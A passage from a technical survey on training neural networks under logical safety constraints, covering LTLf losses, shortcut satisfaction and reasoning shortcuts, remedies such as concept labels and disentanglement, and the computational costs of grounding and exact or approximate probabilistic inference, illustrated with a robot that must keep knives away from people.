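More recent work applies a penalty to whole sequences of actions, but without a proof. In *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026) train transformers on recorded journeys through a grid. LTLf is a temporal logic for sequences that end, and can express rules such as "never enter a bomb cell, and eventually reach a goal".

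Their software turns the formula into an automaton, whose state records how much of the rule the journey has satisfied so far. The transformer generates sample journeys in which each step is nearly a definite choice but still has a gradient. A differentiable version of the automaton computes the probability that each journey satisfies the rule. The logic loss is the negative logarithm of the average of these probabilities, and a weight α between 0 and 1 sets its share of the total loss.

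The experiments used two existing designs, the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. The table compares ordinary training with the best setting of α for each rule.

| Model and rule | Rule satisfied | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs | 0 → 1.000 | 0 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0 |
| Decision Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0 → 1.000 | 0 → 1.000 | 1.000 → 0 |
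| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs | 0.353 → 0.499 | 0.018 → 0.027 | 0.647 → 0.470 |
| Trajectory Transformer, avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.018 → 0.047 | 0.647 → 0.650 |

The same kind of loss thus took one model from complete failure to complete success, while the other still hit bombs in about half of its journeys or more. Ansarifard and colleagues call this difference surprising and don't explain it. The results also depend heavily on α, and an engineer could find the right value only by testing. For the Decision Transformer, values up to 0.4 changed nothing. At 0.6 the agent avoided every bomb but never reached a goal, and it did both only at 0.8.

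Another limitation is that the loss scores journeys generated by the Trajectory Transformer, not those the real agent takes. The model predicts states as well as actions, so a generated journey includes its prediction of where each move leads. If the model wrongly predicts that a move will miss a bomb, the penalty can be low even though the real agent hits it. Ansarifard and colleagues acknowledge that shields give stronger safety guarantees, but a shield typically needs an explicit model of the environment, which their method doesn't need. Shields also can't enforce the part of the rule about eventually reaching a goal.

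### Satisfying "if … then" by denying the "if"

At α = 0.6, the Decision Transformer obeyed the rule about bombs but did nothing useful. A classifier can similarly satisfy "if P then Q" by predicting that P is false, which makes the implication true regardless of Q.

This explains the classifier with 18.7% accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues found that networks learned to satisfy "if the picture may be a cat, then a dog is at least as likely as a frog" by giving "cat" a low probability, even for pictures of cats. The constraint then holds, but the classifier can no longer recognise cats. With the Reichenbach implication, whose gradients follow the usual patterns of inference most closely, accuracy fell further, to 13.1%.

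The problem is harder to notice when accuracy doesn't fall. In the task with even and odd digits, networks trained with four of the logics always gave the odd digits, as a group, a higher probability than the even digits, so the half of the rule about even digits never applied. Prediction accuracy hardly changed, because a single even digit could still have the highest probability. The problem showed up only in a count of how often each condition was true.

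Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, tested this by removing the labels from all images of the digit 6 and instead supplying the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. The network should learn to recognise a 6 from this rule, but it can also satisfy the rule by never classifying a rotated image as a 9. The table's figures are percentages, and its last two columns refer to images of the digit 6.

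| Method | Accuracy on all digits | Rule satisfied | Satisfied by answering "6" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.7 |

With semantic loss, the network satisfied the rule on 97% of the sixes but recognised none of them. Computing the exact probability of the rule doesn't help here, because the network does satisfy the rule, only in an unintended way.

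Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "not P, or Q" and give each side its own weight, which training adjusts together with the network. The loss is a weighted average of how far each side is from being true. In their experiment, the weights settled on the intended side for sixes, and accuracy was close to that of a network trained with all the labels. On a different set of handwritten digits, the network satisfied the rule by answering "6" in 75.2% of cases.

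The formula itself doesn't favour the intended side, since the weights move towards whichever side is easier to satisfy. The labelled nines probably help, because a network trained to recognise real nines can't easily avoid classifying an upside-down six as a nine. A safety rule without such labelled examples may not benefit as much.

### When the network stops seeing the blade

The robot can satisfy its prohibition by moving the knife away, but its perception network can also satisfy it by misjudging the scene.

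In the running example, the product penalty's slope is about 1.04 with respect to `near(knife,ann)` and 0.55 with respect to `sharp(knife)`. Both are positive, so gradient descent lowers both scores if it can update the perception network. If only `sharp(knife)` changes, falling from 0.95 to 0.05, the violation score drops from 0.342 to 0.018 and the penalty almost disappears, even though the knife is still as close to Ann as before.

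Which mistake the network learns first depends on how close each score is to 0 or 1. If an S-shaped curve produces both scores, the gradient on the network's raw output is about 0.26 for `near` but 0.026 for `sharp`, because the curve is nearly flat at 0.95. The network would therefore start by overestimating the distance. But the same knife may appear in thousands of training scenes at many distances, and all of them push `sharp(knife)` in the same direction.

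Labelling whole scenes, as Ye and colleagues do for NEUPRO, stops training from rewarding a network that misses every blade, but the network can still reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

### Reasoning shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) calls such a solution a reasoning shortcut, defined as a way of scoring the concepts (here, the ground atoms) that fits the training labels as well as any network could but doesn't match the true concepts. More examples of the same kind don't remove the shortcut, because it already fits them perfectly.

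In one example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. The network learns to classify pedestrians as red lights and still stops every time it should. An engineer then reuses the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives towards the pedestrians.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count the shortcuts. Let g be a true combination of concepts, β(g) the verdict that the rules give it, and α(g) the combination that the network reports. A network fits all the labels if

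β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training

Every such α except the correct one is a shortcut. Suppose the robot is certainly holding an object, and the only unknowns are whether the object is sharp and whether it is near Ann. Of the four combinations, only "sharp and near" is a violation. The network must report that combination correctly, but it can report each of the other three as any of the three safe combinations. This gives 3³ = 27 solutions, of which 26 are shortcuts.

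One of the 26 treats every object as sharp and reports "near" only when a sharp object is near, so all its verdicts are correct. But if an engineer reuses `near` in a rule requiring the robot to slow down close to people, the robot won't slow down when it carries a cup past Ann.

A penalty without labels for violations is worse. The network can then avoid the penalty entirely by reporting each of the four combinations as one of the three safe ones. There are 3⁴ = 81 ways to do this, and the correct way of reporting them isn't among these because it incurs a penalty whenever a sharp object is near Ann.

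Shortcuts depend more on the rules and the data than on how the loss is computed. Marconato and colleagues show that the same shortcuts can affect DeepProbLog, semantic loss and fuzzy logic. They also found shortcuts in experiments with large, unbiased datasets.

### Remedies and what they cost

Marconato and colleagues analyse several remedies by how many solutions each one leaves. Applied to the robot's two open questions, with all four combinations in the training data, their conditions give these counts:

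| Remedy | What the engineer has to provide | Solutions left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 |
| Reconstruction | a second network that must recover the scene from the reported concepts | 6 |
| A second task | labels for another rule, such as "slow down near people" | 4 |
| Labels for `sharp` | a label for the object in each combination | 4 |
| Labels for `sharp` and a second task | both of the above | 1 |
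| Disentanglement | a network in which each score depends only on its own concept | 1 |

Reconstruction forces the network to give each combination a different output, but the network can still swap the outputs for the three safe combinations. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels.

Disentanglement needs no extra labels, which makes it look like the best option, but it depends on having all four combinations in the training data. If the data contains no blunt objects near people, two solutions remain, and one of them treats everything as sharp. It is also hard to guarantee that a network's classification of a blade doesn't depend on the person next to it. Marconato and colleagues tested several remedies and found that the unsupervised ones have clear limits and that no approach works widely.

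Later researchers have looked for ways to supervise concepts with less labeling. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) trains networks around prototypes, a few labeled, typical examples that anchor the meaning of each concept. It reports significant improvements in learning the correct concepts, both on artificial tasks and on BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes. Its theoretical result assumes that examples of the same concept lie close together in the network's internal representation, which might not hold for a concept such as "sharp object" that includes both knives and scissors.

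*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) reviews several other approaches, including BEARS, which estimates a network's uncertainty to detect and reduce shortcuts. The paper also cites a 2025 proof by van Krieken and colleagues that the independence assumption keeps networks from correctly representing uncertainty about combinations of concepts. Networks that make this assumption are therefore less able to signal that they may have learned a shortcut.

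An engineer can also add constraints that rule out the wrong readings. Marconato and colleagues call this the most direct remedy, but they note that it may be impossible without also ruling out the correct concepts. Few constraints hold in the robot's scenes as strictly as the laws of arithmetic. A sharp object can be near a person or far away, so no valid constraint can rule out either case.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) adapt their matrix method, which gives every network output its own ground atom. They report that it significantly reduces the denial of conditions and the confusion of concepts. In one test, they train a network on just four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The sums alone allow three readings of the digits, including one that takes 2 for 3, 3 for 2 and 4 for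 3.

The constraints in the worked example contain more information than the sums do. For a total of 5, the constraint requires the network to read the first digit as 2 and the second as 3, which excludes the other two readings. In this dataset, that is nearly the same as labelling the digits, so some of the improvement may come from the constraints rather than the matrix method.

No remedy is guaranteed to work in general. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to the subject, includes an impossibility result on bounding the risk of reasoning shortcuts.

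### Where shields, verifiers and concept labels help

A shield that rejects unsafe actions enforces the rule in each case, not just on average. It also enforces the rule in scenes encountered after training, as long as the perception network and the model of consequences remain accurate. It does not correct misread concepts, because it uses those concepts to decide which actions are unsafe.

A verifier closes the first gap for the inputs it checks, but closes the second only as far as an engineer can describe the later inputs. For a thermostat, that description can cover the full range of temperatures, but for a camera it usually covers only a small neighbourhood around each test image. The verifier can't detect a shortcut, because it proves statements about the network's own outputs. For example, it could correctly prove that the violation score never exceeds 0.05 for a network that never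 recognises a blade.

Labels for `sharp` and `near` address the third gap, but they don't make the robot obey the rule, and they fix the meaning of the predicates only in scenes like the labelled ones. Violation scores alone aren't enough to test the result, because they can be low either when the robot keeps its distance or when it no longer recognises knives. An engineer also needs to measure the accuracy of each predicate separately, using labelled scenes that the network hasn't seen, including blunt objects near people and sharp ones far away.

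## Can compiled rules scale to real safety constraints?

Plain Datalog can already handle more facts than a robot is likely to meet. In *XLOG*, Dubrovin, Pospelov and Sabitov (2026) tested Soufflé, a system that compiles Datalog to C++, on networks of up to 1.2 million links. After a one-off compilation of about 13 seconds, it counted all the triangles (sets of three points that are all linked to each other) in the largest network in 3.77 seconds. The rule for finding a triangle has three variables, more than the robot's prohibition has.

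Most of the computational load comes from making the rules differentiable. A strict program can ignore every false atom, but a neural network gives almost every atom a small positive score, so the software has to keep them all. Learning the rules or computing exact probabilities adds to the load. Researchers who grade rules with t-norms often say they avoid exact probabilities for speed. Rader and Russo reply that NeurASP failed on larger tasks because of its implementation, not the limits of the method. They are right about several benchmarks, but some of the computational demands described below would remain even with perfect software.

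### Grounding

A rule with v variables has nᵛ ground versions over n objects. For 1,000 objects, the robot's three rules have about 2 million between them. Now suppose the engineer also forbids the robot to hold a sharp object in the same room as a person:

```
violation :- holding(O), sharp(O), in(O,R), in(P,R), person(P).
```

This rule has three variables, so it has a billion ground versions. Just recording which five atoms belong to each version takes 20 gigabytes, at four bytes per atom.

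Declaring types greatly reduces the number of combinations. If the 1,000 objects consist of 900 things, 80 people and 20 rooms, only 900 × 80 × 20 = 1.44 million combinations make sense. But the engineer has to know for certain which objects are people. If a network classifies them, it may give a coat on a hook a score of 0.1 for being a person, and somebody has to choose whether to count the coat as a possible person.

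The software could also drop every ground rule whose body is very unlikely to be true. The probability that at least one dropped rule's body is true is at most the sum of their individual probabilities. With a cut-off of one in a million, dropping 1.44 million ground rules gives a limit of 1.44, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The cut-off would have to be about one in a billion to keep this probability below 0.2%.

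A better order of evaluation helps too. If the software first combines `in(O,R)` with `in(P,R)`, it lists every pair of an object and a person in the same room before it checks what the robot is holding. Dubrovin and colleagues' GPU system, XLOG, can match all the conditions of such a rule at once. On triangle queries designed to produce huge intermediate lists, this was about 28 times faster than XLOG's own method of combining conditions two at a time. The speedup was for strict facts and depends on most combinations being absent.

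### Memory for learning rules

∂ILP, which learns rules by weighting every candidate clause, scales worst. Ten two-argument predicates and 100 objects give 10 × 100² = 100,000 ground atoms. For a clause with one extra variable, the index tensor lists 100 pairs of supporting atoms for each ground atom, or 20 million entries in total. A second extra variable raises this to 2 billion.

The pairs of clauses cost far more. Evans and Grefenstette give formulas for the two largest uses of memory. If n is the number of ground atoms, C the number of objects, T the number of rounds and M the number of clause pairs, the system stores

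2 × n × T × M numbers for the scores in each round, and

3 × n × C × M numbers for the products inside each clause.

Their small example had one background predicate and 464 clause pairs. With nine background predicates, the same pruning rules leave 576 clauses for the first template and 386 for the second. The table assumes one predicate to learn, three rounds and four bytes per number.

| Background predicates | Objects | Clause pairs | Memory |
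|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 464 | 11 GB |
| 9 | 10 | 222,336 | 32 GB |
| 9 | 100 | 222,336 | 27 TB |

The memory in the last row would fill about 340 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and most workplaces would need a larger vocabulary than that row assumes. Going from 10 objects to 100 multiplies the memory by about 850, because the larger formula grows with the cube of the number of objects.

This limit applies only to learning. The learned clauses contain no constants, so an engineer can learn `holding` from scenes with ten objects, print the program and run it as ordinary Datalog on scenes with a thousand. The number of predicates is harder to reduce, because the engineer would have to guess beforehand which ones the rule needs. XLOG includes a version of ∂ILP that avoids the cubic growth by storing only the combinations that occur, but Dubrovin and colleagues describe it as a beta and don't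 test it on an external benchmark.

### Proof paths in Neural Theorem Provers

Every symbol in an NTP matches every other to some degree, so a rule with two conditions has about K² proof paths over K facts. *End-to-End Differentiable Proving* trained on 80% of the 10,686 facts in the Kinship benchmark, which gives one such rule about 73 million proof paths for each goal, and it used 20 of these rules. The robot's prohibition is worse because it has four conditions. Suppose there are 500 facts about single objects and 500 about pairs. An NTP can reject a match outright when the numbers of arguments differ, but that still leaves 500⁴, or 62.5 billion, ways to match the four conditions directly against facts.

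Rocktäschel and Riedel's shortcut keeps only the K best matches for a rule's first condition, where the engineer chooses K. They acknowledge that this no longer guarantees an exact gradient. The shortcut can also make a safety rule miss a dangerous object. If the robot carries a tray with twelve objects and K is 10, all twelve match `holding(O)` perfectly, and the NTP discards two of them, possibly including the knife, before checking whether they are sharp. The engineer can reduce this risk by putting the rarest condition first, so that the search starts from the sharp objects.

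### Why exact probabilities are hard

Weighted model counting is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. If every atom has probability 0.5, each of the 2ᵐ assignments to m atoms has the same weight, so multiplying the formula's probability by 2ᵐ gives the number of assignments that satisfy it. This counting problem is #P-complete, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and few people expect to.

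A hard class of problems can contain easy cases, and the robot's scene looks like one. With the tray, one knife and any number of people, the probability that the scene is safe needs only one extra multiplication for each person. This changes when the system is also unsure who is a person. Imagine that it monitors a warehouse where several robots may each be holding a blade. Let hᵢ be the probability that object i is sharp and in a robot's grip, and qᵢⱼ the probability that it is near figure j. If all these are independent, then

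P(safe) = Σ P(S) × Πᵢ [1 − hᵢ × (1 − Πⱼ (1 − qᵢⱼ))]

The sum runs over every set S of figures that might be the real people, and the product inside it runs over the figures in S. With 50 figures there are 2⁵⁰ sets, about 10¹⁵. The engineer could sum over sets of objects instead, so the number of figures or the number of objects, whichever is smaller, determines how many sets the sum must cover. One robot with three blades gives only 2³ = 8 sets, however many people there are.

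Better algebra doesn't remove the problem in general. Dalvi and Suciu proved in 2004 that it is #P-hard to compute the probability of a query that links an uncertain property of O to an uncertain property of P through an uncertain relation. The prohibition in the running example has this form, so it is a hard case once there are many blades and many doubtful figures. Real warehouses are easier if most pairs are so far apart that the software can set `near` to exactly zero, which splits the calculation into small groups.

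Approximation is also limited, because an estimate with bounded relative error must distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny positive one, which requires finding out whether the formula has any solution. Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt proved in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) that approximating the gradients is intractable in general but becomes tractable during training. Their estimator samples satisfying assignments and, under mild assumptions, needs only a logarithmic number of calls to a solver that searches for one solution. In their experiments, existing approximations without accuracy guarantees had trouble training networks even on problems small enough to solve exactly.

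### Listing answer sets

NeurASP also does unnecessary work because it lists the answer sets one by one. For two numbers of N digits each, the sum 10ᴺ − 1 has 10ᴺ answer sets, which is 10 for single digits, 1,000 for three-digit numbers and a million for six-digit numbers. Adding column by column would require considering at most 200 combinations of two digits and a possible carry in each column, or 1,200 for six digits.

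The robot's scene has the same property. With three shared atoms (for the gripper, the tray and the blade) and ten people, NeurASP would list 7,169 safe answer sets. With thirty people it would list 7.5 billion, while the arithmetic circuit for the same scene needs one factor for each of the 33 atoms. So if NeurASP fails on a large scene, that isn't evidence that the exact probability is infeasible to compute.

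Rader and Russo kept the listing and sped up everything around it. They replaced nested loops with operations on whole tables of numbers, and called the solver once for each distinct label. They compared their version with the original NeurASP and with SLASH on a machine with two 28-core Intel Xeon processors and an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada GPU. In the card tasks, a network takes photographs of playing cards as input and learns to recognise all 52 cards from the sum of their values.

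| Task | Average number of answer sets | Original NeurASP | SLASH | Rader and Russo's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two digits | 5 | 10 min | 50 s | 27 s |
| Is a digit among five images? | 50,000 | 4 h 13 min | 6 h 22 min | 12 min |
| Sum of two cards | 27 | 46 min | 30 min | 6 min |
| Sum of three cards | 950 | 3.9 days | 10 h 20 min | 2 h 6 min |
| Sum of four cards | 40,130 | over 100 days | over 30 days | 17 h 52 min |

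(The times over 30 days, and the 3.9 days, are extrapolations from partial runs.)

Rader and Russo's version is exact, so it can't miss a rare hazard that the original would have found. It was also faster than SLASH on every task, even though SLASH prunes unlikely outcomes. In these tests, SLASH called the solver for every example in every pass through the data, which took 90,000 calls for digit addition when 19 were enough. This weakens the case for pruning, because much of the time it was meant to save was spent on repeated work.

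Even with the gain in speed, accuracy fell as the number of cards grew. The trained network got the sum right 97% of the time with two cards but only 60% with four, and the share of cards it identified fell from 98% to 86%. Rader and Russo suggest that a network can lower its loss by fitting any of the many answer sets, most of which are wrong. This problem is much worse for the label "safe", because it fits nearly every combination of atoms.

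This version also fails at determining whether a digit appears among twenty images. Rader and Russo attribute the failure to millions of answer sets, but that figure is far too low, since twenty digits have 10²⁰ combinations. Yet the probability that the digit is absent is just the product of twenty factors. The same calculation would apply to a knife and twenty people.

### Reusing circuits on a GPU

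XLOG compiles the rules into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does, but evaluates it on the GPU. It also uses a solver to prove that the circuit matches the formula it came from, so a bug in that step can't change a safety penalty unnoticed. The proof doesn't cover the earlier steps that turn the program into the formula. Checking the proof took about 99% of the compilation time in one set of tests.

Training reuses the compiled circuit, which spreads the compilation time over many steps. On a small digit task using a GPU with 12 gigabytes of memory, the first pass through the data took 71.7 seconds and later ones took 0.25 seconds. Keeping the circuit made a three-pass training run 2.74 times faster than rebuilding it in every pass, and the speedup would grow with more passes.

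For single questions, however, XLOG is slower than ProbLog2, an established system that runs on ordinary processors. On five small probabilistic programs, ProbLog2 gave the same answers 45 to 100 times faster, taking 9 to 19 milliseconds for each, while XLOG needed about 0.8 seconds to compile and check a new circuit. Dubrovin and colleagues, who work for XLOG's developer, Brainyblaze Dynamics, are unusually open about unfavorable results in their whitepaper, but nobody appears to have confirmed its figures independently.

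When someone walks into a robot's scene, the new person adds atoms, and the rules need a new circuit. An engineer can avoid the delay of recompiling by compiling the rules in advance for, say, twenty people and setting the scores of absent people to zero. Rader and Russo's version could reuse its stored answer sets in the same way, provided the list was short enough to store. If a program needs more memory than the GPU has, XLOG stops with an error, so the engineer learns of the problem. Stopping is inconvenient during training and would be dangerous in a moving robot without a backup.

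### Keeping only the likeliest proofs

Scallop instead accepts an approximate answer. It attaches a list of proofs to every derived fact. When a rule combines two facts with "and", Scallop joins each proof of the first to each proof of the second. When several rules derive the same fact, it pools their proofs. After either step, it keeps only the k most probable proofs. With k = 3, for example, joining two facts produces up to nine proofs, and Scallop keeps at most three. This stops the lists from growing as the reasoning gets longer.

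*Lobster* (Biberstein, Li and colleagues, 2025) moved this kind of reasoning to the GPU. It runs existing Scallop programs unchanged and was 5.3 times faster on average across eight applications, and over 100 times at best. It reserves a fixed amount of memory for each fact by working out beforehand how long a proof can get and keeping only one proof, which Biberstein and colleagues find sufficient for many programs.

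One example is Pathfinder, where the task is to decide whether dashed lines connect two dots in a picture. A network estimates which neighbouring squares of a grid are linked, and a recursive rule, much like the one about stacks, finds a path. The combined system used only the most likely path between any two squares and was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for a purely neural one. Lobster cut the combined system's training time from 41 hours to 32, a much smaller gain than the average.

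The approximation often reduces accuracy only slightly. Dubrovin and colleagues trained XLOG and Scallop on the same 20,000 digit images, and XLOG's exact method was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.7% for Scallop. But in digit addition only one pair of digits is correct, so a well-trained network gives one proof nearly all the probability, whereas the probability of a hazard can be spread across many unlikely proofs.

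The canteen with fifty people, where SLASH's pruning reduced the probability of a violation from 0.23 to zero, is such a case. The knife is near each person with probability 0.008, so each person provides one proof with probability 0.684 × 0.008, or about 0.005. The violation score now depends on k:

| Proofs kept | Violation score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.053 |
| All 50 | 0.226 |

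With a limit of 0.05 on the probability of `violation`, the robot could walk through the canteen if the software kept three proofs, but not if it kept ten. In a program without `not`, an extra proof can only raise that probability, so leaving proofs out can only make the scene look safer than it is. For a rule that grants permission, leaving proofs out errs on the side of caution.

Several minor hazards can also crowd out a serious one. Suppose the same atom, `violation`, covers spilled water and knives, and three cups near laptops each have a proof with probability 0.3. With k = 3, only those three proofs are kept, so the network gets no gradient from a proof about a knife with probability 0.05. Separate atoms such as `spill_risk` and `blade_risk` would keep the spill proofs from displacing the knife proof.

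The engineer could also have the software add up the probabilities of all the proofs it discards. If the robot commits a violation that none of the kept proofs covers, at least one discarded proof must hold, so the total is an upper limit on the probability of such a violation. The limit also holds when the software discards partial proofs. In the canteen with k = 10, the forty discarded proofs total 0.22, which is too much to ignore. For SLASH, the fifty discarded outcomes total 0.4. To keep that total below 0.001, SLASH would have to retain 99.998% of the probability for each person instead of 99%, and it would then prune nothing in this scene.

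XLOG also offers random sampling as an approximation. It draws true or false for each uncertain atom, runs the strict program, and repeats this many times. A hazard with probability 0.001 is missing from all 1,000 samples about 37% of the time. But sampling gives a confidence interval, so after 1,000 samples without a violation, the engineer can conclude that the probability of a violation is below roughly 0.3%. A list of the best k proofs does not give such a limit by itself.

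### The size of published tests

The impressive numbers come mostly from tests that have nothing to do with safety.

| Test | Subject | Size |
|---|---|---|
| NEUPRO | robot safety rules | 102 rules, one photograph at a time |
| Probabilistic shield in Pacman | avoiding ghosts | up to 40 sensors and four steps ahead |
| PS2-RL | staying in a lane or below a height | up to 10 state variables |
| NTP on Kinship | family relations | 104 people, 26 relations, 10,686 facts |
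| CL-STE | Sudoku | 8,991 clauses |
| Rader and Russo's four cards | arithmetic | 52 possible cards in each of four photographs |
| Soufflé and XLOG | counting triangles | up to 1.2 million links |

The largest test by far uses facts that are either true or false, without truth scores or gradients. NEUPRO has the most rules of the safety tests but no time steps. The Pacman shield looks ahead, but only in a simple game. None of the three combines many rules, many objects and a long time span, as a busy kitchen would.

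### Few rules, many situations

Scaling can be a problem even with few safety rules, because the amount of computation depends more on the number of variables per rule and the number of objects than on the number of rules. A thousand rules with two variables each have 900,000 ground versions over 30 objects, while a single rule with three variables has a million over 100 objects. A robot arm may need only a hundred rules, and NEUPRO already runs that many on one GPU, but those rules could still be hard to scale if they have more variables or cover more objects.

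Planning over time multiplies the number of situations again. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and must plan ten seconds ahead, the prohibition has 30 × 30 × 100 = 90,000 ground versions. These fit easily in memory, but combining their scores is a bigger problem. Log-sum-exp with γ = 0.01 gives a violation score of 0.11 even if every version scores zero. If each version scores 0.0001 because the network never outputs exactly zero, the probabilistic sum is 0.9999.

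If exact counting treats all those small errors as independent, it doesn't help here, because its result is just as close to 1. To keep the total below 0.05, the average ground version would have to score less than about one in 1.7 million, and few engineers could show that a camera-based network is that reliable. The hard maximum stays at 0.0001, but it also wouldn't reflect a real risk that builds up over many moments.

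Exact lookahead becomes slow even sooner. In the Pacman tests, evaluating a fifth step would take about 19 minutes if the time grew by the same factor as it did from the third step to the fourth. A learned estimate of future safety, like the critic in Ascari and colleagues' option-level shield, avoids this calculation but is not exact. Control barrier functions need no lookahead for distances and speeds, but they get harder to find and verify as the number of state variables grows.

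A check at run time needs much less grounding than a training penalty. If a language-model agent works with 100,000 documents and 10,000 possible recipients, the rule against sending confidential documents outside the company has a billion ground versions. When the agent proposes to send one document to one address, the guard evaluates only one of them. A robot about to lift a tray with five objects in a building with 80 people has 400 object-person combinations to check, no matter how many other objects the building contains. Strict rules over recorded facts need little enough computation for this, and a small exact circuit may too.

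Predicates with open-ended meanings also take a lot of work to define and test. A rule about sharp objects is one line long, but `sharp` has to cover knives, broken glass, needles and any new sharp objects the robot encounters. Engineers can't settle what the word should include by adding computing power, and somebody has to test the network on each kind of object. To show with 95% confidence that a predicate is wrong less than 1% of the time, the network has to classify about 300 labelled test images without a mistake. A hundred predicates would need about 30,000 labels, and more whenever the robot moves to a workplace with different objects.
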